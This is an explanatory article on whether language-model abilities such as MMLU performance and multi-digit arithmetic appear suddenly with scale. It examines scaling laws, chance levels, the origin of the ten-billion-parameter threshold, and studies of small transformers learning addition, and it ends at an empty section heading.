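# Does language-model ability appear suddenly with scale? Arithmetic, multilingual and benchmark performance, and the ten-billion-parameter threshold

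## What does it mean for an ability to appear with scale?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Since about 2018, developers have improved these models largely by scaling them up, using more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more training text and more computation. Performance on many tasks rose steadily with scale, but between 2020 and 2022 researchers reported tasks on which models scored at or near the level of guessing until they reached a certain size and then did much better. These tasks included three-digit arithmetic, question answering in Persian and a large set of exam questions. Researchers call an ability with this pattern emergent. On the exam questions, scores began to improve somewhere above ten billion parameters, and that figure came to stand for the minimum size of a useful language model.

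Whether such abilities really switch on at some size, or only look as if they do, is partly a question about measurement.

### Size, data and compute

A model's size is its number of parameters, which are the numbers that training repeatedly adjusts to improve the model's predictions. Text enters the model as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The web text used for training in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

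The pre-training loss is the average penalty on a model's predictions during pre-training, the long first stage in which the model only predicts text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. It is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.30 for one tenth, and zero for a probability of one. A lower loss means better predictions.

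Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the whole process takes. A simple formula approximates it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of six. For each token, the model performs two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which brings the total to about six.

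Brown and colleagues introduced GPT-3, a family of eight OpenAI models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives 2.34·10²² FLOP for the 13-billion-parameter model and 3.15·10²³ for the 175-billion-parameter model. Brown and colleagues list 2.31·10²² and 3.14·10²³ because they use unrounded parameter counts.

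Every GPT-3 model saw the same amount of text, so size and compute rise together within the family, and a plot against either has the same shape. Models from different families can differ in size but use the same compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used as much compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, and beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Describing a model as having ten billion parameters is therefore incomplete without the amount of text it was trained on.

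### Loss falls smoothly

The reason sudden abilities surprised people is that loss behaves so regularly. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that, when training data is not the bottleneck, loss follows a power law in the number of parameters:

L(N) = (k / N)^0.076, with k ≈ 8.8·10¹³

Doubling a model's parameters cuts its loss by 5%, whatever its starting size, and a thousandfold increase cuts it by about 41%. The relation is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Researchers call this kind of regularity a scaling law. Brown and colleagues followed the corresponding line for compute two orders of magnitude further and saw only slight departures from it.

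Hoffmann and colleagues later fitted a fuller formula, in which the loss is the sum of three terms. The first shrinks as parameters increase, the second shrinks as training tokens increase, and the third is a constant representing the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove.

These formulas all predict that loss falls smoothly with scale. Kaplan's law predicts a fall of roughly 18% between 13 and 175 billion parameters, with no break in the trend. If an ability appears in that range, it can't be detected from the loss curve alone.

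### Benchmarks and the level of guessing

Loss measures how well a model predicts text in general. To test whether the model can add numbers or answer a law question, researchers use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers and a scoring rule.

A model that only continues text can take such a test if the tester phrases the question as text to continue. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) gives an example in which the input ends with "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is", and the most likely continuation is the answer. In few-shot prompting, the tester puts a few solved examples before the question. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100. The model's parameters don't change, so it can use the examples only as part of its input. One-shot prompting uses one example, and zero-shot prompting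 uses an instruction but no examples.

Chance level is the score expected from random guessing. It is 25% for a question with four options and practically zero for an addition problem, because there are so many possible wrong answers.

The exam benchmark at the centre of the ten-billion figure is MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Its questions each have four options and cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice material for US graduate admission and medical licensing exams. Untrained online workers got 34.5% right. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts in each field would get about 89.8%.

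One high-school mathematics question asks how many numbers there are in the list 25, 26, …, 100. The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23, and the input ends with the word "Answer:". The correct answer is B; subtracting 25 from 100 and forgetting to count both ends gives A. In the few-shot version, up to five solved questions from the same subject come first. The model assigns a probability to each of the tokens A, B, C and D rather than writing out a solution, and the tester takes the most probable letter as its answer. A correct response therefore requires both finding the answer and matching it to the right letter.

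### How far from 25% is "above chance"?

A model that guesses will not score exactly 25%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. If each question is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score s on n questions is √(s(1 − s)/n). The MMLU test set has 14,042 questions in the version that most researchers use, so at a score of 25% this gives

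√(0.25 × 0.75 / 14,042) ≈ 0.0037

or about 0.4 percentage points. The usual 95% interval is 1.96 times as wide on each side, which puts pure guessing between about 24.3% and 25.7%.

That interval is too narrow for testing whether a model knows anything, partly because training also involves chance. A model's parameters start from random values, and different starting values produce a slightly different model. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten seven-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting values. Their MMLU scores averaged 25.9%, with a standard deviation across models of about 0.5 points.

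The correct answers are also not spread evenly across the four letters. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) reports that A is correct 3,222 times in the test set and D 3,776 times. A model with no knowledge would score 22.9% by always answering A and 26.9% by always answering D. A weak model that favors one letter can score anywhere in between. It seems safest to treat any MMLU score from about 23% to 27% as chance, and to require a margin of more than a point or two before calling a model slightly better than guessing.

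Scores on single subjects are far noisier. Some subjects have only 100 questions, which makes the standard error 4.3 points at a score of 25%, so a score of 33% is still compatible with guessing. In high-school statistics, D is correct for 102 of 216 questions, so always answering D would score 47%. Miller adds that questions in related groups, such as several about one passage, carry less information than the same number of independent questions. On one reading benchmark, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

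Few of the papers that reported sudden abilities included such intervals. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for computing them, evaluation scores are still largely reported without error bars.

### Two claims in one definition

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do. Both sides of the later dispute adopted this definition. On a few-shot task, it means that smaller models score at about chance and larger models score well above it. The idea goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson, whose 1972 essay "More Is Different" argued that a large enough quantitative change can produce a qualitative one. Wei and colleagues concluded from the definition that one could not have predicted an emergent ability by extending the trend of the smaller models.

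*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers use "emergent" more loosely, for any ability that nobody trained the model to have. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, surveys the concept across the sciences and defines it by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. He lists discontinuity and unpredictability among the features often associated with emergence, and finds it unsettled whether either is necessary or sufficient. But the argument over language models is almost entirely about those two features.

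*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) names two properties of emergent abilities, sharpness and unpredictability. Sharpness means that the ability goes from absent to present over a very short range of model sizes. Unpredictability means that nobody could tell from smaller models at what size this would happen.

Sharpness and unpredictability are separate properties, and either can occur without the other. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump grows steadily with practice, but her chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A coach could have forecast roughly when that rise would come by measuring her jumps, but not by only counting cleared hurdles. An ability might also improve slowly,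 over a hundredfold range of model sizes, from a starting point that no one had predicted.

The picture also shows a weakness in Wei and colleagues' inference. A later rise cannot be extrapolated from flat scores, but other measurements of the same models may not be flat. Schaeffer and colleagues make this point, arguing that all-or-nothing scoring rules produce the apparent jump.

Taken literally, the definition fits nearly every ability, since a model with one or two parameters can do nothing. Wei concedes this in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* and passes on a suggestion from the linguist Tal Linzen to name the size at which the ability appears. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that this size depends on the model family and its training, so they did not intend a threshold measured in 2022 to apply to every model. They point to 14 tasks on which two models of 137 and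 175 billion parameters scored near chance, while PaLM, a Google model, scored above chance at 62 billion.

### What the plot does to the curve

Graphs of emergent abilities nearly always have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each step to the right multiplies the size by the same factor. Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023) objects that such an axis can manufacture a threshold. Its example is a straight line, accuracy = 25 + 0.3X. If X is the number of parameters in billions, the line gives these values:

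| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy (%) | Gain over the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.03 | – |
| 1 | 25.3 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 28.0 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 55.0 | 27 |

The four rows are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, so the curve looks flat and then rises steeply, even though each additional billion parameters adds the same 0.3 points. Sampling error strengthens the illusion of a sudden jump. The gain from 0.1 to 1 billion parameters is smaller than the standard error of an MMLU score, so anyone who tested only those two models would see no trend.

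This worry applies to MMLU. A straight line from 25% at zero parameters to the 43.9% that Hendrycks and colleagues measured for the largest GPT-3 passes through 26.4% at 13 billion parameters, where the measured score was 26.0%. At 6.7 billion the fit is worse, 25.7% against a measured 24.9%, but a gap of that size is unremarkable given sampling error and random initialization. So the GPT-3 scores on MMLU do not by themselves show that anything special happens at a particular size, and there are too few of them to show that the true relation is a straight line.

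In reply to the general objection, Wei redrew the GPT-3 arithmetic results on a linear axis. The jump between about 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there, though harder to read. He also argues that a logarithmic axis is the natural choice because developers choose model sizes by multiplication. PaLM, for instance, came in versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Both points seem right for arithmetic, where the jump is large, but they are less convincing for MMLU.

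Those sizes are also too far apart to show how abruptly accuracy rises. GPT-3 has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a gap of more than thirteenfold, so the published points would look the same whether accuracy rose gradually from 20 billion or jumped at 150 billion. With enough intermediate models, the rise would presumably turn out to be continuous. Wei grants that it is hard to believe a model with 1,000,000 parameters would score 50% on a two-option task and one with 1,000,001 would score 90%.

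Wei does not think that finding a smooth curve by testing more model sizes would settle much. Scores would still stay flat up to some size and then rise, and the flat part would give no warning of the rise. Wei observes that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but that other behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half its compute. Adding the missing sizes can therefore weaken the case that an ability appears suddenly without showing that it was predictable. Testing predictability requires forecasting a large model's performance from small models and then training the large one.

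## Where does the ten-billion-parameter figure come from?

The figure comes from one paragraph about MMLU in the 2022 survey of emergent abilities by Wei and colleagues. They compared three families of models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less, which they equate with about ten billion parameters, did no better than guessing on average across MMLU's 57 subjects. Models with 70 to 280 billion parameters did much better. Wei and colleagues found this striking because it could mean that a model has to pass that size before it can answer knowledge questions across many subjects, unless it can look things up in an external store. They suggest elsewhere that a larger network may have room to memorize more facts.

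Ten billion is therefore the top of the range in which models failed, and the size at which they began to succeed could be much higher. The same paper's table of thresholds puts MMLU at 70 billion parameters for Chinchilla, 175 billion for GPT-3 and 280 billion for Gopher. Each figure is the size of the largest model in that family.

### The scores at each size

The few-shot scores behind the claim are as follows.

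| Family | Parameters (billions) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.7 (probably 0.35) | 25.9 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 (probably 1.3) | 24.9 |
| GPT-3 | 13 (probably 6.7) | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 43.9 |
| Gopher | 0.4 | about 25 |
| Gopher | 1.4 | about 27 |
| Gopher | 7.1 | 30.0 |
| Gopher | 280 | 60.0 |
| Chinchilla | 7.1 | around 25 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 67.6 |

The GPT-3 rows list two sizes because OpenAI sold access to four models, named Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, without disclosing their sizes. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed they had 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. The open research group EleutherAI later ran the four models on other benchmarks and compared the results with the scores OpenAI had published for each GPT-3 size. Curie got 68.5% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, which is closer to the published 67.4% for the 6.7-billion model than to the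 70.9% for the 13-billion one. Ada's and Babbage's scores matched those of the 350-million and 1.3-billion models. EleutherAI calls this evidence suggestive rather than ironclad, but the match is close on most of the tests.

If this is right, the at-chance score usually attributed to a 13-billion-parameter model came from a model half that size, and the next GPT-3 model is 26 times as large, not 13 times. The GPT-3 scores still fit a straight line about as well as before.

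The Gopher scores fit the claim less well. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports a score for each subject at four model sizes. The 7.1-billion-parameter model's simple average over the 57 subjects is 30.0%. Every subject has at least 100 questions, so the standard error of that average is at most about 0.6 points, and 30% is well above what guessing would produce. Yet Wei and colleagues describe the seven-billion-parameter versions of both Gopher and Chinchilla as performing at around 25% in all four groups of subjects, even though the Gopher model averaged 31% on the social sciences.

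Some of this excess may not reflect knowledge. On high-school statistics, the 7.1-billion-parameter model scored 47.2%, exactly the score from answering D every time. But always answering D gives only 26.9% over the whole test, so a bias toward one letter probably doesn't account for all five points.

Gopher's scores therefore seem to rise slowly, from about 25% to 27% to 30%, before jumping to 60%, but the jump spans a 39-fold increase in size. A straight line from 25% at zero parameters to 60% at 280 billion passes through 25.9% at 7.1 billion, so the smaller model scored above the line. The pattern was similar on RACE-h, a reading exam for high-school students, where the four models scored 27.2%, 26.0%, 30.6% and 71.6%, from smallest to largest.

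The average also hides large differences between subjects. Between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, Gopher's score on marketing rose from 27.4% to 83.3%. On high-school mathematics it went from 23.0% to 23.7%, and on abstract algebra it fell from 28.0% to 25.0%. A benchmark with more mathematics would have shown a threshold at a larger model size for the Gopher family, or no threshold at all.

For Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues reported only the 70-billion-parameter model's score, 67.6%. A group of 73 competitive forecasters had on average expected the best model to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that in March 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues note that, because of the cost of training, they had only two comparable large-scale runs, Gopher and Chinchilla, and no tests at intermediate scales. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model is about ten times the size of the 7.1-billion-parameter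 one and was trained on nearly seven times as much text, so it used about 66 times as much compute.

Comparisons between families need some caution because the testers asked the questions differently. The GPT-3 input began by describing a set of multiple-choice questions with answers. The Gopher input began by describing "a highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI", and its solved examples repeated the text of the correct option after the letter. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) warn that model developers often produce MMLU scores in inconsistent ways that make them hard to compare. Such details might affect a four-point difference between a small Gopher and a small GPT-3, but a thirty-point rise within the Gopher family doesn't depend on them.

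### Small models that were already above chance

The paper that introduced MMLU also contains results that don't fit a ten-billion-parameter minimum. Besides GPT-3, Hendrycks and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, a version of Google's T5 that other researchers had trained further on existing question-answering datasets. They did not train it further for MMLU.

| UnifiedQA parameters | MMLU accuracy (%) |
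|---|---|
| 60 million | 29.3 |
| 3 billion | 43.7 |
| 11 billion | 48.9 |

The three-billion model practically tied with the largest GPT-3, which has 58 times as many parameters. Even the 60-million model did better than the GPT-3 models that were supposedly 45 to 200 times its size. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, on question-answering data and on the MMLU questions set aside for development, and it scored 32.4%. Two smaller models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 27.9% and 27.1% after the same training, barely better than guessing.

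UnifiedQA had two advantages over GPT-3. It had been trained to answer questions, and it could write out an answer instead of producing a letter. The testers then chose whichever option shared the most words with that answer. The results show that three billion parameters were enough to hold the knowledge, or whatever else it takes, to score 44%, but because of these advantages they don't show that an untuned model of that size could have passed the few-shot test in 2020. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that size is a key component of strong performance but that further training on questions also helps, and they partly credited the large body of text on which Google had trained T5.

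So the ten-billion-parameter claim was plausible only for models that answer from a few examples in the input, without first being trained on the task. Wei and colleagues do place it in their section on few-shot prompting. Without that condition, the claim is stronger, and evidence against the stronger claim already existed two years before the number appeared.

### Thresholds from 40 million to 540 billion

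MMLU is one entry in a long list. The table of thresholds in Wei and colleagues gives, for each ability, the smallest model that had shown it in some family. A selection:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition with written working | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9·10¹⁹ |
| Recognizing toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3·10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3·10²² |
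| Judging whether its own answers are right | Anthropic model | 52 billion | 2.6·10²³ |
| Following instructions after tuning | FLAN | 68 billion | 1.3·10²³ |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0·10²³ |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1·10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5·10²⁴ |

The sizes in the table range from 40 million to 540 billion parameters, a factor of 13,500. The smallest is for the scratchpad, a technique in which researchers train a model to write out the intermediate steps of a sum before the result. It helped LaMDA, a Google model family, with eight-digit addition from 40 million parameters upward. The largest is for Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell in which sense a sentence uses a word. GPT-3 performed at chance on this test even at 175 billion parameters when it saw one solved example, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the network's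 design was at fault. PaLM later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had proposed.

Of the 22 entries that give a size, four are below ten billion parameters, one is at 11 billion, one is at 13 billion, and sixteen are at 52 billion or more. The gap between 13 and 52 billion is weak evidence of a natural boundary, because the paper's list of models includes only one in that range, a LaMDA with 29 billion parameters. A threshold can only be recorded at a size that someone has trained and tested. Each entry is therefore an upper limit for one model family, and the true threshold lies somewhere between that size and the next smaller model.

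Perhaps the paper's best evidence that models below ten billion parameters are at a practical disadvantage comes from instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. Google researchers had found that it made models with eight billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks and helped only at 68 billion. But Wei and colleagues report that another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter T5 model. They also cite OpenAI's InstructGPT. After training on human feedback, its 1.3-billion-parameter version did better with human raters than much larger models.

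"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" states that its aim is "not to characterize or claim that a specific scale is required" for an ability to emerge. PaLM succeeded at 62 billion parameters on 14 tasks that the larger LaMDA and GPT-3 failed. The paper suggests that PaLM's training text helped, since it contained more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and that splitting numbers into single digits may have helped too. Nobody had checked which differences mattered, because that would have meant training another model of that size for each one.

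### How the number became a cut-off

Ten billion parameters was already a convenient dividing line before the survey. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues described their main analysis as mostly about models above that size, and they moved several smaller models to an appendix. The term "large language model" did not yet imply that minimum size. In 2021, Rae and colleagues applied it to a generation of models that began with BERT, which had 345 million parameters.

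In November 2022, Wei and Tay, who had both co-written the survey, presented its results to a wider audience in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*. They wrote that performance on arithmetic and on MMLU becomes better than random only above 10²² FLOP. For MMLU, this is the lower end of a wide gap, since the least compute behind any of the high scores was 3.1·10²³ FLOP, about thirty times as much. A reader who takes 10²² FLOP as the point where the ability appears, and converts it to parameters, gets ten billion. McKenzie counts more than 5,500 citations of the survey within four years.

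The idea that size brings special abilities then became part of how the field was defined. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that researchers coined the term "large language model" for models with, for example, tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, because such models have abilities that small ones lack. Its example is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input. *Software Testing with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a recent survey, apparently the same one, focused on models with more than ten billion parameters. It adds that the literature has no formal consensus on a minimum size, since what a model can do also depends on data and compute. Its own review includes smaller models.

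Other papers set the boundary elsewhere, sometimes for the same reason. *Model Compression and Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* (2024) also treats emergent abilities as the mark of a large model, but it sets the boundary at one billion parameters. *Collaborative Hardware and Software Design in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) starts at GPT-2's 1.5 billion and notes that the term has no precise definition. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) also gives one billion as the usual minimum. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) defines "large" by the amount of training data instead of parameters, partly because developers can shrink a model after training it. These are all decisions about what to call a model or which models to review, so they are weak evidence that smaller models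 aren't useful.

Still, someone who tested small open models in 2023 could easily have concluded that there was a ten-billion-parameter threshold. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) lists MMLU scores for several of them. Three models with about three billion parameters scored between 26.6% and 27.1%, the BTLM model of the same size scored 28.1%, and Falcon-RW, with seven billion, scored 26.0%. Models of these sizes now score far above chance.

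The most obvious change was in the amount of training text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use extra compute mainly to make models larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this advice to extrapolation from the early stages of training runs. The largest GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, whereas the later analysis by Hoffmann and colleagues implies that about 20 give the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. They estimate that a model with ten billion parameters should be trained on 205 billion tokens, which takes 1.2·10²² FLOP, so under their recipe ten billion parameters roughly corresponds to 10²² FLOP.

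*Agentic Large Language Models* describes how developers who want a model that is cheap to run have since gone far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, so ten billion parameters no longer corresponds to 10²² FLOP. A one-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens also uses 10²² FLOP. A ten-billion-parameter model trained on ten trillion tokens uses 6·10²³ FLOP, more than any of the GPT-3, Gopher or Chinchilla models in the original comparison.

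## How does arithmetic accuracy change with model size?

Arithmetic is the other task on which Wei and Tay reported that models beat chance only above 10²² FLOP. The evidence is better than for MMLU because Brown and colleagues tested all eight GPT-3 models on arithmetic and published the models' sizes. For each task, they generated 2,000 problems using random numbers from 0 to 99 for the two-digit tasks, 0 to 999 for the three-digit tasks, and so on. Each prompt contained 50 solved examples followed by a question such as "What is 48 plus 76?" An answer counted only if it was exactly right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each size (M = million parameters, B = billion).

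| Size | 2-digit + | 2-digit − | 3-digit + | 3-digit − | 4-digit + | 4-digit − | 5-digit + | 5-digit − | 2-digit × |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 2.00 | 1.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.35 |
| 350M | 4.10 | 1.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.90 |
| 760M | 3.50 | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.70 |
| 1.3B | 4.50 | 2.70 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.85 |
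| 2.7B | 8.90 | 7.35 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.25 |
| 6.7B | 11.9 | 13.6 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.10 |
| 13B | 55.5 | 52.4 | 8.40 | 9.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 7.05 |
| 175B | 100.0 | 98.9 | 80.4 | 94.2 | 25.5 | 26.8 | 9.30 | 9.90 | 29.2 |

Adding longer numbers accurately takes a larger model. The smallest GPT-3 model to get more than 5% of problems right has 2.7 billion parameters for two-digit addition, 13 billion for three-digit addition and 175 billion for four- or five-digit addition. Getting more than 50% right takes 13 billion parameters for two-digit addition and 175 billion for three-digit addition, and no GPT-3 model does so for four-digit addition. Wei and colleagues list 13 billion parameters as the threshold for three-digit arithmetic, but the model of that size still got more than nine in ten problems wrong.

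The scores before the jump are low but not quite flat. On three-digit addition, the eight models, from smallest to largest, solved 3, 9, 6, 11, 15, 18, 168 and 1,608 of the 2,000 problems. Always answering 999, the most common sum, would get about two right. Some of the smaller models' successes may be easy cases, since about 40 of the problems include a number below ten. The models may also have memorized some answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the test problems and found 17 of the additions, about as many as the 6.7-billion-parameter model solved. But they found only two of the subtractions, and the same model solved 21 subtractions. Easy cases and memorization could account for only a small part of the largest model's score. Its wrong answers often left out a carry, which suggests that it was computing sums rather than recalling them.

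Accuracy also depended on the number of solved examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues report that the 13-billion-parameter model got 15.4% of two-digit additions right with no examples, 73.0% with one and 55.5% with fifty. The test therefore partly measured whether the model identified the task.

BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, includes an arithmetic task that combines three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Wei and colleagues plot the results for GPT-3 and LaMDA, each prompted with two solved examples. Scores stay close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rise at 13 billion parameters (about 2·10²² FLOP) for GPT-3 and 68 billion (about 10²³ FLOP) for LaMDA. LaMDA's rise takes roughly five times as many parameters and five times as much compute as GPT-3's, so the improvement does not begin at the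 same size in every language model.

Exact-match scoring also gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that, in the GPT-3 family, the loss on the correct answer to arithmetic problems fell smoothly as model size increased.

### Why addition is hard from left to right

People usually add on paper from right to left, but a language model writes its answer from left to right. Because the units can change the first digit of the answer, the model must in effect finish the whole sum before it writes anything. In 348 + 656, the units add up to 14, and the carry raises the tens from 9 to 10. The tens then carry too, which raises the hundreds from 9 to 10, so the answer is 1004. If the first number were 343, the units would add up to 9, nothing would carry, and the answer would be 999.

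If the model may write the answer backwards, each step needs only one column and the carry into it:

| Step | Digits in the column | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 and 6 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 and 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 and 6 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |

The output is 4001, which is 1004 reversed. The model can compute the carry from the previous column, so it doesn't need to store it. In step 2, the digits 4 and 5 add up to 9, but the digit written is 0, so there must have been a carry.

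Tokenization also makes arithmetic harder. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, notes that a fixed vocabulary splits large numbers in unpredictable ways. One four-digit number might be a single token, and another might be two tokens, split after the first or third digit. The model has to learn separately, for each way of splitting, which digits belong in the same column.

Newer tokenizers are more regular, but they can still misalign the columns. According to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5's tokenizer cuts a number into groups of three digits from the left, with any one or two leftover digits at the end. It would split 2748 + 7256 = 10004 as 274|8 + 725|6 = 100|04. The first token of each number being added ends at the tens digit, but the first token of the answer ends at the hundreds digit.

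Bie and colleagues asked several leading models of 2025 to add numbers of 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. Every model lost accuracy as the numbers grew, and most got a noticeable share of sums wrong by 20 digits. GPT-5 did significantly better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Two kinds of error were shifting one number sideways and mishandling a carry in a column that adds up to 9 or 10. Together they account for 62.9% of GPT-5's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o mostly shifted numbers by three places, and the Gemini models by one.

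The carry mistakes look largely like independent random errors. If a model errs on each borderline column with probability p, it gets a sum with n such columns right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About 19% of columns of random digits are borderline, meaning they add up to 9 or 10, so a 20-digit sum has about four of them and a 100-digit sum about 19. An error rate of 1% per borderline column would give about 96% accuracy at 20 digits and 83% at 100. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code avoided most of these mistakes by writing short programs, though it sometimes copied the result wrongly or did not run any code.

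### Very small models that learn to add

If digit order is a large part of the difficulty, a small model should do much better when it writes the answer backwards. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, tested this with a model of 10.6 million parameters. They trained it from scratch only on additions of numbers with up to three digits, and gave each character its own token. Short numbers and every possible number of carries were well represented among the 10,000 training examples. On sums absent from the training data, the model got 87.2% right in the usual format and 99.97% with the answer reversed.

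The smallest GPT-3 model is about twelve times as large as the small model and solved 0.15% of three-digit addition problems. Even the largest, with more than 16,000 times as many parameters as the small model, scored below it in either format. The comparison is unfair to GPT-3, which also had to learn many other things from the web. But it shows that a network can learn a procedure for three-digit addition without billions of parameters.

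The small model also had not simply memorized its examples. Its training data included at most 1% of the million pairs of numbers below 1,000. When Lee and colleagues removed half of all the numbers from the training data, the model still added the missing numbers correctly in the reversed format.

Accuracy jumped even when model size stayed fixed. In the reversed format, the model went from failing at addition to near-perfect scores between 1,000 and 4,000 training examples. Lee and colleagues offer a partial explanation from linear algebra. A table whose entry in row i and column j is i + j is a matrix of rank 2, because each entry is the sum of one number for its row and one for its column. An algorithm that fills in missing entries of such a matrix fails until it has a number of known entries roughly proportional to the number of rows, and then it suddenly succeeds. For two-digit addition,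 the algorithm and the small model both started to succeed at about 1,500 examples. However, the algorithm can't fill in a row with no known entries, whereas the model could add numbers that were absent from its training examples, so it must have learned in some other way.

The answer format also affected how many examples a model needed to learn longer sums. A model that wrote its answers backwards needed between 1,000 and 5,000 examples to learn one more digit, however long the numbers already were. In the usual format, each extra digit took more examples than the one before. GPT-3's scores fell as the numbers got longer, as one would expect if it also needed more examples for each extra digit.

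This kind of training has limits. The models of Lee and colleagues struggled with numbers longer than those in their training data, and even with numbers of an intermediate length that the data left out. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) still describes longer numbers as an open challenge. Reversing the digits doesn't help every model. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on addition, it did worse with reversed answers than with ordinary ones, presumably because it had already read so many numbers written the usual way.

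Splitting numbers into digits improved arithmetic in a model already trained on ordinary text. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes a version of GPT-2 trained further on numbers split this way. The model did well on four- and five-digit sums, where GPT-3 had done poorly, but multiplication remained harder to learn.

A model that only has to add can be far smaller still. In 2026 Papailiopoulos, one of Lee's co-authors, asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest possible transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code's model had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. Others have since trained much smaller ones.

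### Writing out the steps

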